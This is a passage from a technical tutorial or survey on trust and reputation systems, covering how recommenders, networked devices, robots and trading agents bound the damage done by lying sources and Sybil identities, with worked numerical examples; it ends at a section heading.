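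The standard method limits mistakes because the receiver is wrong only when at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Each mistake therefore removes at least a quarter of the total. If there are *N* witnesses, each starting with a weight of 1, and one of them is never wrong, that witness keeps its weight of 1. After *M* mistakes the total is at most *N*(3/4)<sup>*M*</sup>, which can't be less than 1. For *N* = 1,000, this gives at most 24 mistakes. If the best witness is wrong *e* times, the limit is about

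$$2.41\,(e+\log_2 N).$$

The number of liars affects this limit only through the logarithm, and the receiver doesn't need to know which witness is reliable. But the guarantee is weak unless at least one witness is reliable, because *e* is large if every witness is often wrong. The Influence Limiter's bound on damage, by contrast, holds even if every rater is a liar.

Weighted majority and the Influence Limiter also treat newcomers differently. Suppose one honest witness faces 999 liars that always say the opposite. Under weighted majority, the receiver follows the liars ten times before their combined weight drops below 1. The Influence Limiter gives the honest witness too little influence to trigger a purchase until it has been right roughly ten times. In our buyer's market, following the liars costs an average of 2.5 per item compared with perfect information, while buying nothing costs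 0.5. The liars can also do some damage under the Influence Limiter with their initial allowances. When most witnesses are honest, weighted majority is better because it uses their information from the start.

Witnesses rarely report on every item, and a user usually learns whether an item was good only if it chose that item. *DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, describes a weighted voting system designed for these conditions. Voters can only recommend items, and the user gives feedback on the item it consumed. The system doesn't increase anyone's weight while the voters the user already trusts are giving it enough help, which makes it harder for false identities to gain trust by copying honest votes.

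The user consumes at most on the order of *D* log *M* bad items. *M* is the largest number of false votes on any one item, and *D* is roughly the smallest number of honest users who together have voted for a large share of the good items, say 60 percent. *D* tends to be small because a few people cast a large share of the votes. In tests on a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12 percent of recommendations were bad when each item had up to 10 billion false votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The system can withstand an unlimited number of false identities over time, but it still needs a limit on how many vote on any one item, because the bound grows with *M*.

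### False records among the training data

Some recommenders don't score raters individually. They store everyone's past ratings and predict a new user's tastes from the whole collection, so an attacker can add false records to it. Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit on how much this changes the predictions. If a share *r* of the records is false and the user has rated *m* products, then

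$$\text{distortion}\;\le\;\frac1m\,\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Distortion measures how much the false records change the probabilities the system predicts for a product. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities with and without those records. The formula bounds the average distortion over the *m* products.

The bound applies to *linear* algorithms. If such an algorithm learns from two sets of records together, its prediction is the average of its predictions from each set alone, weighted by size. The probability it gives any complete list of ratings is therefore at least 1 − *r* times what it would be without the false records. The logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one is then at most ln(1/(1 − *r*)) for the whole list. Since the distortions for the individual products add up to the distortion for the list, the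 total distortion an attacker can cause is limited, and the limit on the average per product falls as the user rates more products.

Suppose half of the records are false, and the honest records call every product good while the false ones call every product bad. The system first gives a product an even chance of being good. Once the user rates one product "good", the false records no longer match the user's ratings and lose all their weight. The attacker has used up its entire total of ln 2 on a single prediction.

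Van Roy and Yan also translate the bound into correct yes-or-no predictions. The share of correct predictions falls by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}.$$

If 10 percent of the records are false, this drops below 0.05 once *m* reaches 22, so a system that is normally right 80 percent of the time stays right at least 75 percent of the time. If half the records are false, staying under the same limit takes 139 ratings. The required number grows slowly because false records again affect it only through the logarithm of 1/(1 − *r*), the ratio of all records to honest ones.

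The result assumes that the user's tastes follow the pattern in the honest records, and it limits only the average distortion. Van Roy and Yan suggest that a system could have new users rate about 21 products before it recommends anything. This doesn't quite follow from the theorem, which allows the attacker to know the order in which the user rates products. Suppose all honest users agree, and the false records copy them on the first 21 products and contradict them on the next. The user's first 21 ratings fit the honest and false records equally well, so the false records still have their full share of the weight when the system starts recommending products.

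In our market, a good product's predicted chance of being good would then be 1 − *r*, so the buyer would stop buying it once *r* exceeded 0.2. To sell the buyer a bad product in the same way, the attacker would need more than 80 percent of the records.

#### Which algorithms the bound covers

Linear algorithms are the same as *kernel density estimation* algorithms, which make a separate estimate of a user's tastes from each record and average the estimates. Van Roy and Yan prove a similar result for *asymptotically linear* algorithms, which behave like linear ones as the data grows. Their result for these algorithms holds only in the limit, and it assumes that honest and false records are random draws from fixed distributions. Their version of naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, is asymptotically linear under certain assumptions about the data.

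The bound fails for *nearest neighbour* algorithms, which average the ratings of the past users most similar to the current one. In Van Roy and Yan's counterexample, all honest users agree but leave some products unrated. For every honest record, the attacker adds a copy with the gaps filled by wrong ratings. Then, for every second product, a third of the user's nearest neighbours are false records with the wrong rating, so the algorithm predicts 2/3 where it should predict 1. This error stays the same however many products the user rates.

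The same difference appeared in a test on Netflix film ratings. Van Roy and Yan treated 4,000 users' records as honest and added false ones that promoted half of the 500 films, until 10, 30 or 50 percent of the records were false. The distortion stayed below the bound for kernel density estimation and naive Bayes but went far above it for nearest neighbours. Without manipulation, the two robust algorithms were also at least as accurate as nearest neighbours once users had rated enough films, although none of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system.

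### Trust among agents that rarely meet

The rules so far assume that a receiver hears from the same sources repeatedly or has enough ratings of its own to compare with theirs. In a large community, two members may meet only once. Christiano, who presented his protocol at the 2016 Conference on Learning Theory, handles this case by pooling everyone's payoffs. In his favour game, described at the start, a member can give up 1 unit of payoff to give another member a benefit that is either zero or ρ and averages 1 + ε.

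The protocol keeps a table of trust with an entry *P* for every pair of members. All the entries start at 1.

1. When two members meet, a public random draw decides whether they interact, with probability *P*.
2. If they do, they announce their payoffs.
3. A learning algorithm uses all the announced payoffs to choose two numbers between 0 and 1 for every pair, a *cut* *C* and a *join* *J*.
4. The pair's trust changes from *P* to *P* − *CP* + *J*(1 − *P*).

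For example, with *P* = 0.8, *C* = 0.1 and *J* = 0.02, trust falls to 0.8 − 0.08 + 0.004 = 0.724. If *C* and *J* stayed the same, trust would eventually settle at *J*/(*J* + *C*), or about 0.17.

The algorithm chooses cuts and joins as if it were sorting members into groups. If it strongly joins Alice to Bob and Bob to Carol, it must also join Alice to Carol to some extent. Evidence can therefore link two members who have never met through a chain of acquaintances.

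To see why this protects honest members, suppose an honest group is earning much less than it would by dealing only with its own members. Connecting everyone in the group to each other and cutting them off from outsiders would substantially improve the payoffs. The learning algorithm guarantees that its adjustments do nearly as well as any fixed adjustment of this kind, so a large improvement can't remain available for long. Christiano shows that this works for every possible group at once, so the protocol never has to decide which group is honest and can serve several groups with incompatible tastes.

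#### Keeping track of who owes whom

The algorithm needs a single payoff for each interaction, but a favour leaves one member worse off and the other better off. The protocol therefore gives every member a starting *wealth* of 1. After each favour, it moves some wealth from the member who did better to the one who did worse, and it records the average of the two payoffs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose ρ = 3 and ε = 0.5, so a favour works half the time. If Alice does Bob a favour while both have wealth 1, the recorded payoff is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 if it works and −0.5 if it fails, for an average of 0.25. If Bob keeps taking favours without returning them, his wealth falls. At a wealth of 0.1, even a successful favour from Alice counts as (−1 + 0.1 × 3)/1.1, or about −0.64, which counts towards separating them. A favour from Bob to Alice would count as about 2.6 if it worked, so Bob can recover by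 returning favours.

Bob can also lie by denying that Alice's favours worked. He then gives up less wealth, but every favour to him counts as −0.5. If he returns as many favours as he gets, the favours he returns count as 0.25 on average, so dealing with him still appears to lose money and the algorithm reduces trust in him without determining whether he lied. Christiano notes that a selfish member would do best by lying a little, as long as others still gained from dealing with him.

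Christiano says an ordinary currency would work less well because dishonest members could hoard it until honest ones had too little left to trade with each other. Under his rule, each transfer takes only a fraction of a member's wealth, so wealth never reaches zero and the protocol never has to block honest members for lack of funds. The proof requires that whenever two honest members meet, both have the same expected payoff, as when each is equally likely to be the one who can do the favour.

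#### When the bound becomes useful

With *N* members and *T* rounds in all, the honest group's regret is at most of order

$$\rho\,(NT^2)^{1/3},$$

measured against dealing always and only with each other. Let *k* = *T*/*N* be the number of rounds per member. Each round involves two members, so each takes part in about 2*k* meetings. If a share α of the members is honest, an honest member could have earned αε*k* and loses at most about ρ*k*<sup>2/3</sup>/α to regret. Setting the unknown constant in the bound to 1, the guarantee becomes positive when

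$$k>\left(\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2}}\right)^{3}.$$

With half the members honest, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 3, this is 24³ = 13,824 rounds per member. Before that, the bound doesn't guarantee that honest members do better than they would by never dealing with anyone. It guarantees about 48 percent of the ideal payoff after 100,000 rounds and 76 percent after a million.

The number of rounds needed depends heavily on the share of honest members, α, which enters the threshold to the sixth power. About 400 rounds are enough if 90 percent of members are honest, but more than 200 million are needed if only 10 percent are.

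Christiano thinks the bound can probably be improved to order ρ√(*NT*), which would reduce the 14,000 rounds in the example to about 580. He shows that it can't be improved beyond that order, using a community in which every payoff is a fair coin toss between a gain and a loss, so no protocol earns anything on average. Some members will still have been lucky in their dealings with one another, so in hindsight one can pick out a group that would have done well by dealing only among themselves. A protocol guaranteed to protect every group has to be compared with that one too. As with the random guessers, the loss arises because the receiver can't yet tell merit from luck.

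These figures are for the worst case, and actual performance may be better. But the protocol needs a central calculation that would be slow for a large community. It also assumes that members meet one pair at a time and hear every result before the next meeting. If many pairs meet at once, its regret grows at least in proportion to their number.

### When the receiver never learns the outcome

All of these guarantees depend on the receiver eventually learning the outcome or its own payoff. Without that information, they fail in different ways.

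| Rule | What the receiver must observe | What happens if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence Limiter | Its own later rating of the item | The same identities can repeat their damage on every item |
| Weighted majority | Which witnesses were right | Weights stay equal, so a majority of liars always wins |
| Linear filters | The user's own ratings | False records keep their share of the weight in every prediction |
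| Favour protocol | The members' payoffs | Every pair keeps interacting, so cheats keep collecting favours |

With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, the Influence Limiter's bound on an attacker's total damage is 1. The bound fails if items' quality never comes to light, because the system then can't reduce anyone's allowance. The attacker's identities can push a bad item's prediction from 0.5 to 1, do damage of 0.75, and repeat this on the next item. Over 100 such items, the damage is 75. The designer could restore the bound by deducting the worst-case damage from a rater's allowance in advance and returning it when the outcome arrives. But if no outcomes arrived, the honest raters would use up their allowances too, and soon nobody could influence the predictions.

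In the favour game, the protocol would have no payoffs to learn from, so every entry in the table would stay at 1. With half the members honest and ε = 0.5, an honest member would gain 0.25 per round from other honest members and lose 0.5 on favours to cheats, for a net loss of 0.25. It would lose nothing if it refused all favours.

A cleverer buying rule wouldn't help a buyer that sees only the reports, because the buyer still couldn't tell an honest reporter from one that swaps every label. If it buys a share *w* of the items called good, it earns 0.5*w* per item on offer with the honest reporter and loses 2*w* with the dishonest one. Any rule that profits from the honest reporter therefore loses four times as much to the dishonest one, and the loss grows with every item. The buyer can limit that loss only by limiting how much it stakes on the reports.

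Partial observation is also a problem, because our buyer may learn an item's quality only by buying it. It will eventually discover a false "good" but may not discover a false "bad", so a liar could recommend against a rival's good items without losing influence. Christiano's protocol avoids this by never letting trust fall to zero. In a run planned for 1,000 rounds per member, even a suspected cheat gets to interact at least a tenth of the time. The algorithm divides each payoff by the probability of the interaction, so a payoff of 1 from a pair with a one-in-ten chance of interacting counts as 10, which makes up on average for the interactions that didn't happen. Our buyer could likewise buy a few items that its reporters call bad, though it would lose 4 on each one that really is bad.

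A receiver also cannot safely fill in missing outcomes with another agent's opinion, because the bounds would then limit only the losses that agent recognises. If the agent accepts wrong answers that look plausible, as the quality estimates in Zhang and colleagues' reputation scheme might, the sources of those answers will gain influence every time they mislead the receiver.

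## Deciding when to rely on a report and how much to risk

A buyer that can't tell whether a reporter is honest still chooses which reports to act on and how much to stake. Suppose a good purchase gains *G* and a bad one loses *L*. Buying an item that has a chance *P* of being good earns *PG* − (1 − *P*)*L* on average, which is positive when

$$P>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

This gives our buyer's threshold of 0.8. If the buyer stood to lose 19 instead of 4, the threshold would be 0.95, so the same reporter can be reliable enough for one deal and not for another.

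If half of all items are good and a reporter recommends all the good ones and a fraction *q* of the bad ones, its recommendations are right with probability 1/(1 + *q*). This is why our buyer's limit on *q* was 0.25.

The limit on *q* depends on the share *g* of all items that are good. It is *g*/(4(1 − *g*)), which is only 0.0625 when one item in five is good. When a reporter with *q* = 0.1 calls an item good, it is right 91 percent of the time if half of all items are good, but 71 percent if one in five is. The buyer should follow this reporter only in the first case, even though it is equally dishonest in both.

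A buyer that knows *q* is never worse off on average than one that ignores the reports, because it can always ignore them too.

However, the buyer needs *q* for the deal it is considering. Suppose one deal in ten has stakes ten times as high as the rest, and the reporter lies only on those deals, calling every bad item good. The reporter's overall *q* is 0.1, which looks safe, but a buyer that follows every report loses an average of 1.05 per item. The buyer should therefore keep separate records for small and large deals.

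### When the checks miss some of the lies

In practice the buyer has to estimate *q* from the record, and undetected lies make the estimate too low. Suppose its checks catch a share *p* of the false recommendations and it counts the rest as true. The share it sees as false is then *pq*/(1 + *q*) instead of *q*/(1 + *q*). It keeps buying until this share exceeds 0.2, so for *p* above 0.2 it tolerates any reporter with

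$$q\le\frac{0.2}{p-0.2}.$$

At *p* = 0.5 the limit is 0.67 instead of 0.25, and a buyer that follows a reporter at this limit loses 0.83 per item on offer. If the checks catch 40 percent of the lies or fewer, the buyer never stops following the reporter, even one that calls everything good, which leads to a loss of 1.5 per item.

The remedy is to divide the share of flagged reports by *p*. In the record from the first section, the checks flagged 10 of 100 recommendations but caught only a third of the lies. Dividing 10 percent by 1/3 gives 30 percent, so the buyer should stop. But if it wrongly believed that its checks caught half the lies, it would get 20 percent and think it was breaking even. A cautious designer would use the lowest plausible value of *p*. (A later section covers how to estimate it.)

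Short records can also make a reporter look more reliable than it is. The beta score reaches 0.8 after three good outcomes and no bad ones, but a reporter that is right only 70 percent of the time gets its first three right about a third of the time. The score is calculated as if every level of reliability were equally likely at the start, and buying at 0.8 is sensible if that is true. A buyer that doubts it could wait for fourteen correct reports in a row, which a break-even reporter, right 80 percent of the time, would manage only about 4 percent of the time.

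### Caps on exposure

Since any estimate of *q* may be wrong, the buyer also needs a limit that doesn't depend on it. Suppose the buyer can lose at most *s* in each round, and acts for *d* rounds before it learns how the first purchase turned out. If it eventually discovers every lie and stops relying on the reporter after the first discovery, it loses at most *s* × *d* to that reporter. With one purchase per round, a maximum loss of 4 per round, and items that fail after ten rounds, the limit is 4 × 10 = 40.

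If each lie comes to light only with probability *p*, a reporter that lies in every round tells 1/*p* lies on average up to and including the first one that the buyer will discover. The buyer acts on another *d* − 1 before it finds out, so its average loss is

$$s\left(\frac1p+d-1\right).$$

At *p* = 0.1 this is 76, but an unlucky buyer can lose far more. If no lie is ever detected, the loss grows by 4 every round and reaches 400 after 100 rounds.

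The buyer could instead cap the number of purchases whose outcome it doesn't yet know. With a cap of five, it never has more than 20 at risk at once. The cap also slows trade with honest reporters, because the buyer can make only five purchases every ten rounds.

This cap limits the total loss if the buyer keeps each purchase open until it shows a clear outcome. Undiscovered lies then soon fill all five places, and the loss stops at 20. But if good items don't show a clear outcome either, trade with honest reporters also stops after five purchases. If the buyer instead closes each unclear purchase after ten rounds and counts it as a success, the liar can take another 20 every ten rounds.

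### Balances of help

Agents that trade favours can measure their exposure by how much help others owe them. In *Believing Others*, Sen, Biswas and Debnath simulated 100 agents that each deliver 500 packages from a central depot. An agent can ask another to carry its package along, which adds less work for the helper than it saves the agent that asked.

Sen and colleagues don't set a fixed cut-off on the balance. The chance that an agent helps falls smoothly as more of its help goes unreturned:

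$$\Pr(\text{help})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\dfrac{C-\beta\bar C-B}{\tau}\right)}.$$

Here *C* is the extra cost of the favour and *C̄* is the helper's average cost per task. The balance *B* is the help the helper has received from the other agent minus the help it has given. A higher β makes agents more generous, and a higher τ makes the fall more gradual.

*Believing others* (Sen, 2002), a longer version of the study, used τ = 0.75 and compared β = 0.5 with β = 2. The average task cost about 4. With β = 0.5, an agent that asks for a favour costing 2 gets it half the time if it is a stranger, 6.5 percent of the time if it already owes 2, and 0.5 percent of the time if it owes 4. This works much like a cap, although the chance never reaches zero.

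The simulations included selfish agents, which ask for help but never give it. With β = 0.5, the selfish agents did worse than the helpful ones until they made up about 80 percent of the population. With β = 2, the selfish agents did better than the helpful ones at every mix. However, when only 10 percent of agents were selfish, both groups did better with β = 2 than with β = 0.5. Every pair starts with a balance of zero, so the selfish agents could take their first favours from each helpful agent in turn.

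Sharing information closes this gap. Before helping, an agent can ask all the others for their balances with the one asking for help and use the total in place of *B*. This worked well against selfish agents that told the truth, but other selfish agents lied, claiming that those who had helped them owed them as much as they had given. Sen and colleagues found that once such liars made up more than about 35 percent of the population, the helpful agents stopped helping one another. Sen puts the figure at about 50 percent with β = 2, so the threshold depends on the settings. Liars that also vouched for one another took over at about 25 percent of the population.

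The remedy was to count only the balances reported by agents that have helped the receiver more than it has helped them. Selfish agents never help anyone, so the receiver never counts their reports. The rule protected the helpful agents against both kinds of liar at every mix tested, up to half the population.

Sen acknowledges that the rule assumes helpful agents are also honest. An agent might help its partner and still speak badly of others so the partner has more time for it. He suggests keeping separate estimates of how helpful and how truthful each agent is.

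### Comparing reports with one's own experience

A receiver can use any experience of its own to filter what others report. *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* (Mundinger and Le Boudec, 2018) studies one such filter, the *deviation test*, in a network of mobile devices that forward one another's data. Each device estimates how reliable the others are and accepts a second-hand report only if the report is close enough to its current estimate.

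In the model, an honest device estimates the chance θ that another device behaves well. It counts good and bad observations, lets old ones fade, and uses the share of good ones as its estimate. A liar supplies a share *m* of all the observations and always reports the worst possible behaviour. The honest device accepts these reports only if its estimate is at most Δ, and gives each accepted report a weight of ω compared with 1 for an observation of its own. The estimate can then settle in two ways:

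- If it stays above Δ, the device rejects every lie and its estimate settles at the true value θ.
- If it stays at or below Δ, the device accepts every lie and its estimate settles at (1 − *m*)θ/(1 − *m* + ω*m*).

The false value can last only if it is itself no higher than Δ, which requires

$$m\ge\frac{\theta-\Delta}{\theta-\Delta+\omega\Delta}.$$

With θ = 0.8, Δ = 0.4 and ω = 1, the test fails when half of the observations come from the liar. Below that share, the device's estimate returns to about 0.8 even from the most pessimistic starting point. Without the test, a liar that supplied 20 percent of the observations would lower the estimate to 0.64.

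Mundinger and Le Boudec confirmed this in simulations. When 20, 40 or 45 percent of observations came from the liar, the estimate settled near 0.8 in all 100 runs. When 80 percent did and old observations faded faster, the estimate moved back and forth between values near 0.8 and values near the false value, 0.16.

The limit applies to the share of observations, not the share of liars, so one very active liar can exceed it. In a simpler model, Mundinger and Le Boudec (2004), in *Analysis of a Robust Reputation System for Self-Organized Networks*, expressed the same limit as (θ − Δ)/Δ lies for each observation the device makes itself, which equals one with these numbers.

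#### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance (Δ) of 0.4 protects this device's reputation against slander but not against false praise, because a perfect rating differs from 0.8 by only 0.2. Resisting both requires a Δ smaller than both θ (0.8 here) and 1 − θ (0.2 here).

False praise is the greater danger for our buyer. Suppose a reporter's recommendations are right 70 percent of the time, and a liar that supplies half of the buyer's observations always gives the reporter a perfect rating. With Δ = 0.4, the buyer accepts the praise and its estimate of the reporter's accuracy rises to 0.85, so it follows the recommendations and loses 0.5 per purchase on average. With Δ = 0.1, the lies have no lasting effect unless they make up at least two thirds of the observations.

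A narrow tolerance also makes devices reject true reports. Suppose a device that has behaved well 80 percent of the time suddenly starts behaving well only 10 percent of the time. Even with a tolerance of Δ = 0.4, an honest device rejects its peers' reports of this bad behaviour until its own estimate of how often the device behaves well has fallen to 0.4. If old observations fade by 1 percent at each step, as in most of the simulations, this takes about 85 steps on average.

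Mundinger and Le Boudec note that liars would be harder to filter out if they exaggerated less. Suppose a liar can guess the honest device's estimate and always reports a value exactly Δ below it. The device accepts every report and, with ω = 1, its estimate settles at

$$\theta-\frac{m\Delta}{1-m}.$$

When Δ = 0.4 and a liar supplies 20 percent of the observations, the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Extreme lies from the same source, however, would have had no lasting effect. When Δ = 0.1, the estimate falls only to 0.775.

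### Waiting before trusting

Sometimes a receiver has evidence about a source that doesn't depend on what the source reports. For example, robots that communicate by radio can analyse the direction of incoming signals and notice that several supposedly separate robots are transmitting from the same place. A single measurement is too noisy to rely on. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) works out how much a group of robots gains by collecting more measurements before using one another's messages.

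The honest robots want to agree on a weighted average of their starting values. In every round, each robot also gets a *trust observation* of each neighbour, a number between 0 and 1 that averages more than 0.5 for honest neighbours and less than 0.5 for malicious ones. The method works as follows:

1. For an observation window of *T*₀ rounds, each robot collects trust observations and keeps its own value unchanged.
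2. It adds up the amounts by which a neighbour's observations exceed 0.5, counting shortfalls as negative, and trusts the neighbour if the total is at least zero.
3. It then starts averaging its value with those of its trusted neighbours, giving each a weight of at most 1/κ. It keeps updating the totals, so it can still change its mind about a neighbour.

Let *c* be the distance between 0.5 and the average observation of a malicious robot. After *n* observations, the chance that such a robot still passes as honest is at most e<sup>−2*nc*²</sup>. Each time it passes, it contributes at most η/κ to a neighbour's value, where η is the largest value that any robot may send. Yemini and colleagues add up these contributions over all malicious neighbours and all rounds after the window. With *H* honest and *M* malicious robots, the total influence of the malicious robots that pass as honest is, with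 probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{\eta HM}{\delta\kappa}\cdot\frac{e^{-2c^2T_0}}{1-e^{-2c^2}}.$$

With 15 honest and 30 malicious robots, η = 5, κ = 10, δ = 0.05 and *c* = 0.2, the bound for a window of 100 rounds is about 20, which is useless because no value can exceed 5. The bound drops to 0.36 for 150 rounds and 0.007 for 200, so each additional 50 rounds divides it by about 55. A similar bound, which also falls exponentially, covers the error from wrongly excluding honest robots.

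Yemini and colleagues also simulated 15 honest robots with up to 30 malicious ones, using much weaker evidence. Trust observations averaged 0.55 for honest robots and 0.45 for malicious ones, so *c* was only 0.05. With a window of 150 rounds, the honest robots' error was negligible in every scenario.

The proven bound doesn't explain this success. With 30 malicious robots and δ = 0.05, it is above 400,000 at 150 rounds and doesn't fall below 0.5 until about 2,900. The bound is loose because it covers the worst possible noise. At the middle of the three noise levels in the simulations, a given malicious robot has less than one chance in ten million of passing after 150 observations, but the general inequality guarantees only that this chance is at most 47 percent. A designer who knows the variance of the noise can use sharper bounds, which Yemini and colleagues also provide.

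The method tolerates any number of malicious robots, as long as the honest ones form a connected network, because its evidence comes from outside the messages. But that evidence has to reveal the relevant kind of dishonesty. A test for duplicate transmitters won't expose a single real robot that lies about its value. If the trust observations of a lying robot average 0.5 or more, no waiting period is long enough to expose it. The proof also assumes that these averages never change, so it doesn't cover robots that change their behaviour after the waiting period ends.

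#### Building up trust gradually

Waiting delays the whole task, and the robots have to agree in advance when to start. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, replaced the window with a gradual increase in trust. Each robot updates its value from the first round, but a term that shrinks over time pulls it back towards its starting value:

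$$x_{t+1}=\lambda_t x_0+(1-\lambda_t)\times(\text{average of its own and its trusted neighbours' values}).$$

Suppose a robot starts at 10, and a liar that it wrongly trusts has raised the average to 40. With λ = 0.9 the robot moves only to 13, while with λ = 0.1 it moves to 37. λ should therefore be high at first, when mistakes about neighbours are most likely, and fall as the robot gathers evidence. Setting λ to 1 during the window and 0 afterwards gives the earlier method.

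How fast λ should fall depends on the task. The more slowly it falls, the closer the robots end up to the value they would have reached without any liars, but the longer they take to agree. It must still approach zero, because a constant λ would keep pulling each robot towards its own starting value and they would never agree.

Our buyer could build trust the same way by starting with small purchases and raising its cap as the record grows. The influence allowances in the previous section also grow with a good record, but they require the receiver to learn the outcomes. The robots don't need outcomes because they have the trust observations.

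### Trust earned on a different task

Sen's agents can all deliver any package, so a record of past help applies equally to every future request. He points out that when tasks require different expertise, agents must learn how competent the others are at each type of task.

Suppose a reporter has been right about 86 of 90 pumps but only 6 of 10 motors. Its beta score over all 100 reports is 93/102, or about 0.91, so the buyer follows its recommendations on motors too. If the reporter is still right on 60 percent of motors, the buyer loses 1 per motor on average. A separate score for motors would be 7/12, or about 0.58, and the buyer would ignore the reporter's recommendations on them.

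The reporter's motives may also differ between tasks. It might gain nothing from the buyer's choice of pump but earn a commission on motors. Its honesty about pumps would then be weak evidence that it will be honest about motors.

How much a clean record shows also depends on how many lies the checks catch. Suppose a reporter lies in 20 percent of its reports. If the checks catch 90 percent of lies about pumps, the reporter has only about a 0.3 percent chance of making 30 pump reports without a flag. If they catch 10 percent of lies about motors, it has about a 54 percent chance of making 30 motor reports without one. A clean record is therefore strong evidence of honesty about pumps but weak evidence of honesty about motors.

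Separate scores give the buyer less data for each task, so it may want to carry over part of an existing record, but even a small part can be too much. If each pump report counts as a tenth of a motor report, the reporter's score for motors starts at 9.6/11, or about 0.87, and the buyer will follow the reporter's motor reports before seeing any results on motors. If each counts as a fiftieth, the score starts at about 0.72, and the reporter needs two good outcomes on motors to reach 0.8, compared with three for a newcomer.

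## Handling agents that earn trust and then lie

Any score built from past reports is reliable only if the reporter keeps behaving as it has. An agent can exploit this by being honest until others rely on it and then lying. After 90 honest reports and 10 lies, the beta score is 91/102, or about 0.89, if the checks caught every lie, and 101/102, or about 0.99, if they caught none. Both scores are above our buyer's threshold of 0.8, so the buyer keeps following the reporter.

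If all the deals were the same size, the buyer would still gain 50 overall, with 90 gains of 1 and ten losses of 4. If the lies came on deals ten times as large, the buyer would lose 310 overall. Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, calls lying on the larger deals *value imbalance* and lists it among several ways of cheating that Kerr and Cohen studied in simulated markets. According to Zhang, sellers who combined these methods could defeat every trust model that Kerr and Cohen tested.

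The obvious remedy is to weight each entry by its stake. The record then has 90 good outcomes and 100 bad ones, the score is 91/192, or about 0.47, and the buyer stops dealing with the agent. But if the checks miss the lies, the ten large deals count as 100 good outcomes and the score rises to 191/192. Weighting by stake therefore makes the checks on large deals more important.

The beta score also ignores the order of the reports. After 90 honest reports, the score is 0.99, and it takes 22 caught lies in a row to bring it below 0.8. If old reports fade, so that each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10 percent, the 90 honest reports count as about ten, and two caught lies bring the score below 0.8. But then no reporter can score above 11/12, or about 0.92, and three more honest reports raise the liar's score back to 0.8.

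### Why a dishonest agent tells the truth first

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver that depends on an informed sender for several rounds. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver learns after each round whether the report was true, so a single lie permanently exposes an enemy. Sobel shows that an enemy may tell the truth in the early rounds to be more credible when more is at stake.

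In a two-round example of our buyer's market, the second deal is four times as large as the first, and the buyer believes that the reporter is a friend with probability 0.6. An enemy profits only when the buyer takes a bad item. In the second round, an enemy calls every item good because it has no later deals to stay trusted for, so the buyer should follow the reporter only if the probability that it is a friend is at least 0.75.

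If the first item is bad, an enemy can lie at once and gain 1, or tell the truth and wait for the second round. In equilibrium it does each half the time. An honest "bad" therefore raises the chance that the reporter is a friend from 0.6 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. At 0.75 the buyer is indifferent between following a second-round "good" and ignoring it, and follows it half the time. The second item is also bad only half the time, so waiting earns the enemy 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 on average, the same as lying at once.

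When an item is good, an honest seller and a dishonest one will both recommend it, so the recommendation doesn't help the buyer tell them apart. The seller's beta reputation score rises anyway. This means 90 true reports are weak evidence of honesty if they all recommended good items that the seller wanted to sell. A designer could give credit only for true reports that a dishonest seller would have had a reason to falsify.

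Capping the size of deals can remove the incentive to build trust and then lie on a large deal. In an earlier example, a reporter that earned 1 per round and had a discount factor of 0.95 stood to lose 19 if a check was certain to catch its lie. Suppose a lie gains it 2 on an ordinary deal and 20 on a deal ten times as large. It will then be honest about ordinary deals and lie on the first large one. Capping deals at nine times the ordinary size reduces the largest gain to 18, which deters the lie. If checks catch only half the lies, the cap has to be below five times the ordinary size.

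#### Lies that look like mistakes

In Sobel's model the enemy can cheat only once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers, such as company insiders and financial journalists, whose own information is sometimes wrong. Even an honest adviser makes some false predictions, so the public can't be sure that a false one was a lie. In this model, an opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

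Suppose an honest reporter is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a dishonest one with equally good information reverses one report in ten. The dishonest one is then wrong 18 percent of the time. Each wrong report multiplies the odds that the reporter is dishonest by only 1.8, and each correct one multiplies them by about 0.91. Even a buyer that knows what rate of lying to look for, and starts out 90 percent sure that the reporter is honest, needs roughly 150 reports to become 90 percent sure that it is dishonest. About 15 of those reports will be lies.

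Punishing every wrong report more harshly would also hurt honest reporters, who are wrong more than half as often as dishonest ones. Bénabou and Laroque suggest that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed, which would remove the profit from misleading people. Our buyer could similarly refuse to rely on reporters that earn a commission.

#### Why good reputations fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study what happens to reputations in the long run. A player may be a committed type, which always takes the same action, or a normal type, which does whatever benefits it most. The others see only noisy public signals of what it does. Their theorem assumes that every signal can follow any action, that enough signals would reveal which action the player is taking, and that a normal player would want to deviate from the committed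 action if the others expected that action.

Under these conditions, a normal player can't keep a reputation for being committed, because in every equilibrium the others eventually become certain that it is normal. They could stay in doubt forever only if the normal player came to behave just like the committed one. But then they would expect honesty from either type and attribute any bad signal to noise. A lie would have almost no consequences for the normal player, so it would lie, and its lies would gradually show up in the signals.

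The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and a reputation can be very profitable in the meantime. It also depends on lies changing the signals, so an undetectable lie would never wear the reputation down. The main lesson for designers is that a long honest record is no reason to stop checking, because a self-interested agent's honesty depends on others still doubting it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson note that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type. With software agents this may happen naturally, since an owner can replace the model behind an account at any time.

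### Lying before the score updates

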